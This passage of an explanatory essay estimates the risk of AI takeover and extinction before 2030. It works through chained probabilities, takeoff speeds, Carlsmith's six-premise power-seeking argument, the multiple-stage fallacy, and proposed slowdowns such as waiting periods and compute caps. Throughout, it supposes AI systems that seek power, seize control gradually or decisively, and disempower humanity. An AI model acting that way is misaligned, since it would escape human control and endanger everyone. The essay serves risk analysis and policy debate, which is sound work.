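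If the researcher arrives in mid-2027, 30 months remain before 2030. That is enough for a fast or medium takeoff, so this date contributes 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Arrival in mid-2028 leaves 18 months, which is enough only for a fast takeoff, and contributes 0.15 × 0.4, or 6%. Arrival in mid-2029 leaves six months, which is too little for even a fast takeoff. The chance of a decisive strategic advantage before 2030 is therefore 41%.

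Multiplying the 75% by the 70% chance that takeoff isn't slow would give about 53%. That is too high because it assumes late arrivals leave more time than they do.

Suppose an AI with this power has a 0.3 chance of taking over, and a takeover has a 0.25 chance of ending in extinction (Greenblatt's estimate). The chance of takeover is then 0.41 × 0.3, or about 12%, and the chance of extinction is about 3%. The 75% and the 3% come from the same forecast, but a newspaper could report them as a disagreement between two experts.

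The 3% is the chance that such an AI exists before 2030 and eventually causes extinction, so the chance of extinction before 2030 would be lower.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Decisive strategic advantage before 2030 | Resulting extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 3.1% |
| Researcher arrives a year later on every path | 20% | 1.5% |
| Takeoff weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 49% | 3.7% |
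| Takeoff weights of 25%, 25% and 50% | 29% | 2.2% |
| Medium takeoff takes 36 months | 26% | 2.0% |
| Chance of takeover of 0.1 | 41% | 1.0% |
| Chance of takeover of 0.6 | 41% | 6.2% |
| Chance of extinction given takeover of 0.05 | 41% | 0.6% |
| Chance of extinction given takeover of 0.5 | 41% | 6.2% |

The weights of 25%, 25% and 50% deserve more attention than the original ones if the last gap alone has a 50% chance of exceeding two years, which seems reasonable.

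Within these ranges, the timing inputs change the extinction risk by a factor of about 2.5, the chance of takeover changes it by a factor of six, and the chance of extinction given takeover changes it by a factor of ten. People argue far more about timing, probably because it's easier to find evidence on. With timing weights of 25%, 25% and 50% and the lower values for takeover and for extinction given takeover, the risk is about 0.1%. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and the higher values, it's about 15%.

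The example's result can also change sharply with a small change in takeoff length. If the medium takeoff takes 29 months instead of 24, the probability stays at 41%. At 31 months, a medium takeoff after a mid-2027 arrival would no longer finish in time, and the probability falls to 26%. This happens because the example puts all of a year's probability on one day in the middle of the year. A serious estimate should spread it over the whole year.

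### Early arrival and fast takeoff go together

The example uses the same takeoff weights whether the researcher arrives in 2027 or 2029, which treats arrival date and takeoff speed as independent. They are probably related, because if AI research is easy to automate, the researcher arrives early and its later research is likely to go quickly too.

ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) describes a model in which one assumption could affect both. It adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste in two. One part is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large model, which a company can check by running the large model. The other is judging whether a better score means the AI is really more useful, which is much harder to check. If AI improves slowly at the second kind of judgement, by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace,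 the superhuman general agent arrives in February 2029. If it improves six times as fast, which is how quickly it improves at the first kind, the agent arrives in June 2027. An automated AI researcher needs this judgement as well, so slow improvement would probably delay the researcher and then slow down whatever came next.

Suppose the forecaster keeps overall weights of 40%, 30% and 30% but thinks they depend on when the researcher arrives. The weights are 55%, 30% and 15% if it arrives in 2027, and 25%, 30% and 45% if it arrives later or never. The 2027 arrivals now contribute 42.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.85) to the chance of a decisive strategic advantage before 2030, and the 2028 arrivals contribute just under 4 (0.15 × 0.25). That chance rises from 41% to 46%, and the extinction risk rises to about 3.5%.

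A late automated coder could also make takeoff faster because, as Kokotajlo argued, companies would have far more chips by then. The safest method is to use a set of simulations instead of separate weights. Each run has its own arrival date and takeoff speed, so a reader can count the runs that finish before 2030. New evidence then changes the estimates of both at once. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched both a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November and a 1.2-fold one in May, the predictions were slower than with the November figure alone, because those runs had less prior growth.

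Takeoff speed also affects the chance of takeover. In the original example, fast takeoffs make up 40% of all futures but 63% of those in which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage before 2030 (26 of 41 percentage points). Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that rapid progress leaves the world less time to learn from early failures and correct them. A forecaster whose 0.3 averages over fast and slow takeoffs should therefore use a higher figure here. With 0.4, the extinction risk is about 4%.

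### Counting a condition twice

A reader who combines probabilities from several people can easily count the same condition twice. Christiano's estimate of about 10% for an AI takeover within a year already accounts for the chance that companies slow down, so multiplying it by an 80% chance of no slowdown would wrongly reduce it to 8%.

Resistance from governments is easier to count twice. In the example, a decisive strategic advantage might take 96 months partly because of armies and rival AI systems. An AI with that advantage can by definition overcome them, so the 0.3 should cover only whether the AI has bad aims and acts on them, and anything that might stop it from using power it already has. Halving the result because armies might win would count the armies again and give 1.5% instead of 3%.

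It helps to write "given everything so far" after each probability and ask what that includes. If a 50% chance that governments resist successfully seems too important to leave out, it belongs in the length of the last gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Even a calculation that counts everything once can mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give the event only an 11% chance. Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely would have to give each step about 93%, and few people are comfortable giving ten probabilities that high about the future of AI.

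The trouble arises partly because people fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they tend to give later steps the probabilities that seem right today. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance to automated AI research by 2028. If it happens, the sceptic has learnt that AI progresses much faster than they thought, and should raise their estimate for the next step. People may also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could come about without it.

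Carlsmith's report is the usual example in AI safety. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and gave six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The premises concern AI systems that can plan, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science or hacking. He gave a 65% chance that such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, and 80% that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. He gave 65% that such systems will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, 40% that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and 95% that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning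 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The product of the six probabilities is about 5%.

Carlsmith names the fallacy himself. He accepts that people may fail to update on earlier premises, that extra premises tend to push the answer down, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for the last problem. But he replies that a direct guess can also be biased, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again.

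The reply is right about multiplying the probabilities, which is correct whenever each one is conditional on the earlier premises. But the three-premise version is a weak test, as Carlsmith admits, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises. His estimate was also unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for each premise, and by May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

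AI companies now sell agents that plan, and some of these agents outperform nearly everyone at mathematics and hacking, so Carlsmith's first two premises have arguably come true. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10%, but leaving them unchanged would be a case of the fallacy. The later premises should become more likely because the systems arrived more than 40 years before his deadline, which leaves much less time to learn how to control them before they become far more capable.

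A forecaster can check the 3% example by comparing its intermediate results with direct estimates. The example implies about a 12% chance of takeover by an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage before 2030. Christiano puts the chance of takeover in the next year alone at nearly that much, so if he is right, at least one of the example's factors is too low.

In the example, a takeover also requires a decisive strategic advantage. But AI systems might instead gain control gradually, as institutions hand over decisions and can't take them back. If that had a 5% chance in the other 59% of futures, it would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of takeover. With the same 0.25 chance of extinction given takeover, the total extinction risk would be about 3.8%.

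### How slowdowns lengthen the gaps

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow AI down, the gaps between milestones get longer, and the earlier milestones have to arrive sooner for extinction risk to be near-term.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law to pace AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the main passage on slowing recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will start by voluntarily waiting 14 days.

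Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, estimates how much the 14-day wait would delay the loss of control. If six more generations of models were needed to reach that point, and no progress happened while the company waited, the delay would be 6 × 14, or 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the second is the more doubtful. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during the wait with the best model the company is already using, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

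The delay grows as takeoff continues. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the automated AI researcher by about two months and the superhuman general agent by three and a half to five months. The gap between them would lengthen by roughly one and a half to three months. In the fast case above, three extra months would move the researcher's latest useful date from the end of March 2029 to the end of 2028. Lifland's estimates are medians from wide ranges and are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

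Other measures delay AI by more or less than they seem to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The security work may well matter more than the delay.

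A limit on computing power would do much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, subject to independent audits, and shift most of the chips now used for improving AI to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap, which works immediately, with a rule that companies do their research with older models. They also describe a freeze, which would bar companies from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research. A freeze could maintain a gap for as long as everyone obeyed it.

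The next table applies these delays to the probability example. It spreads each year's chance of the researcher arriving evenly over that year, because a single mid-year date is too crude to show a delay of a few weeks. This raises the starting figure from 41% to 42%. The table also assumes that any delay to superintelligence or the intelligence explosion delays a decisive strategic advantage by the same amount.

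| Slowdown | Delay | Decisive strategic advantage before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 40% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 35% |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | 1 year | 22% |

These figures hold only if every leading company complies. If only Anthropic waits, the pace depends on its rivals, which have been within a few months of it for two years.

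If it is unclear whether a slowdown will happen, the overall probability is a weighted average of the two results. With a 20% chance of the one-year delay, that is 0.8 × 42% plus 0.2 × 22%, or 38%. Multiplying 42% by 0.8 alone gives 34%, which is too low because it leaves out the 22% chance of AI getting there before 2030 despite the delay.

Delaying an event from 2029 to 2031 lowers the risk "before 2030", but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what people do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Gould and Bostock quote him as hoping for an extra year or two. A 60-day wait would add about four months. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short, since he expects that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years.

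Safety work can also reduce the risk without moving any dates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, leaving capabilities research alone. The chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger starts that high. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research a given amount of computing power produces, which nobody has measured. If the risk in the example fell by the same proportion as in the 25% case, the chance of takeover would drop from 0.3 to about 0.17, and the extinction risk from about 3% to 1.7%. A one-year delay would lower the extinction risk only slightly more, and a four-month delay would lower it only to about 2.6%.

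The largest proposed slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade of work on alignment. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even so, in the scenario the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

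If such a deal held until 2030, no AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage before then, however early the automated coder or researcher arrived. But Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and agreements between rival powers can collapse. If the two governments signed a deal in 2027 and abandoned it at the start of 2029, with an automated AI researcher already built, a nine-month takeoff would still finish before 2030.
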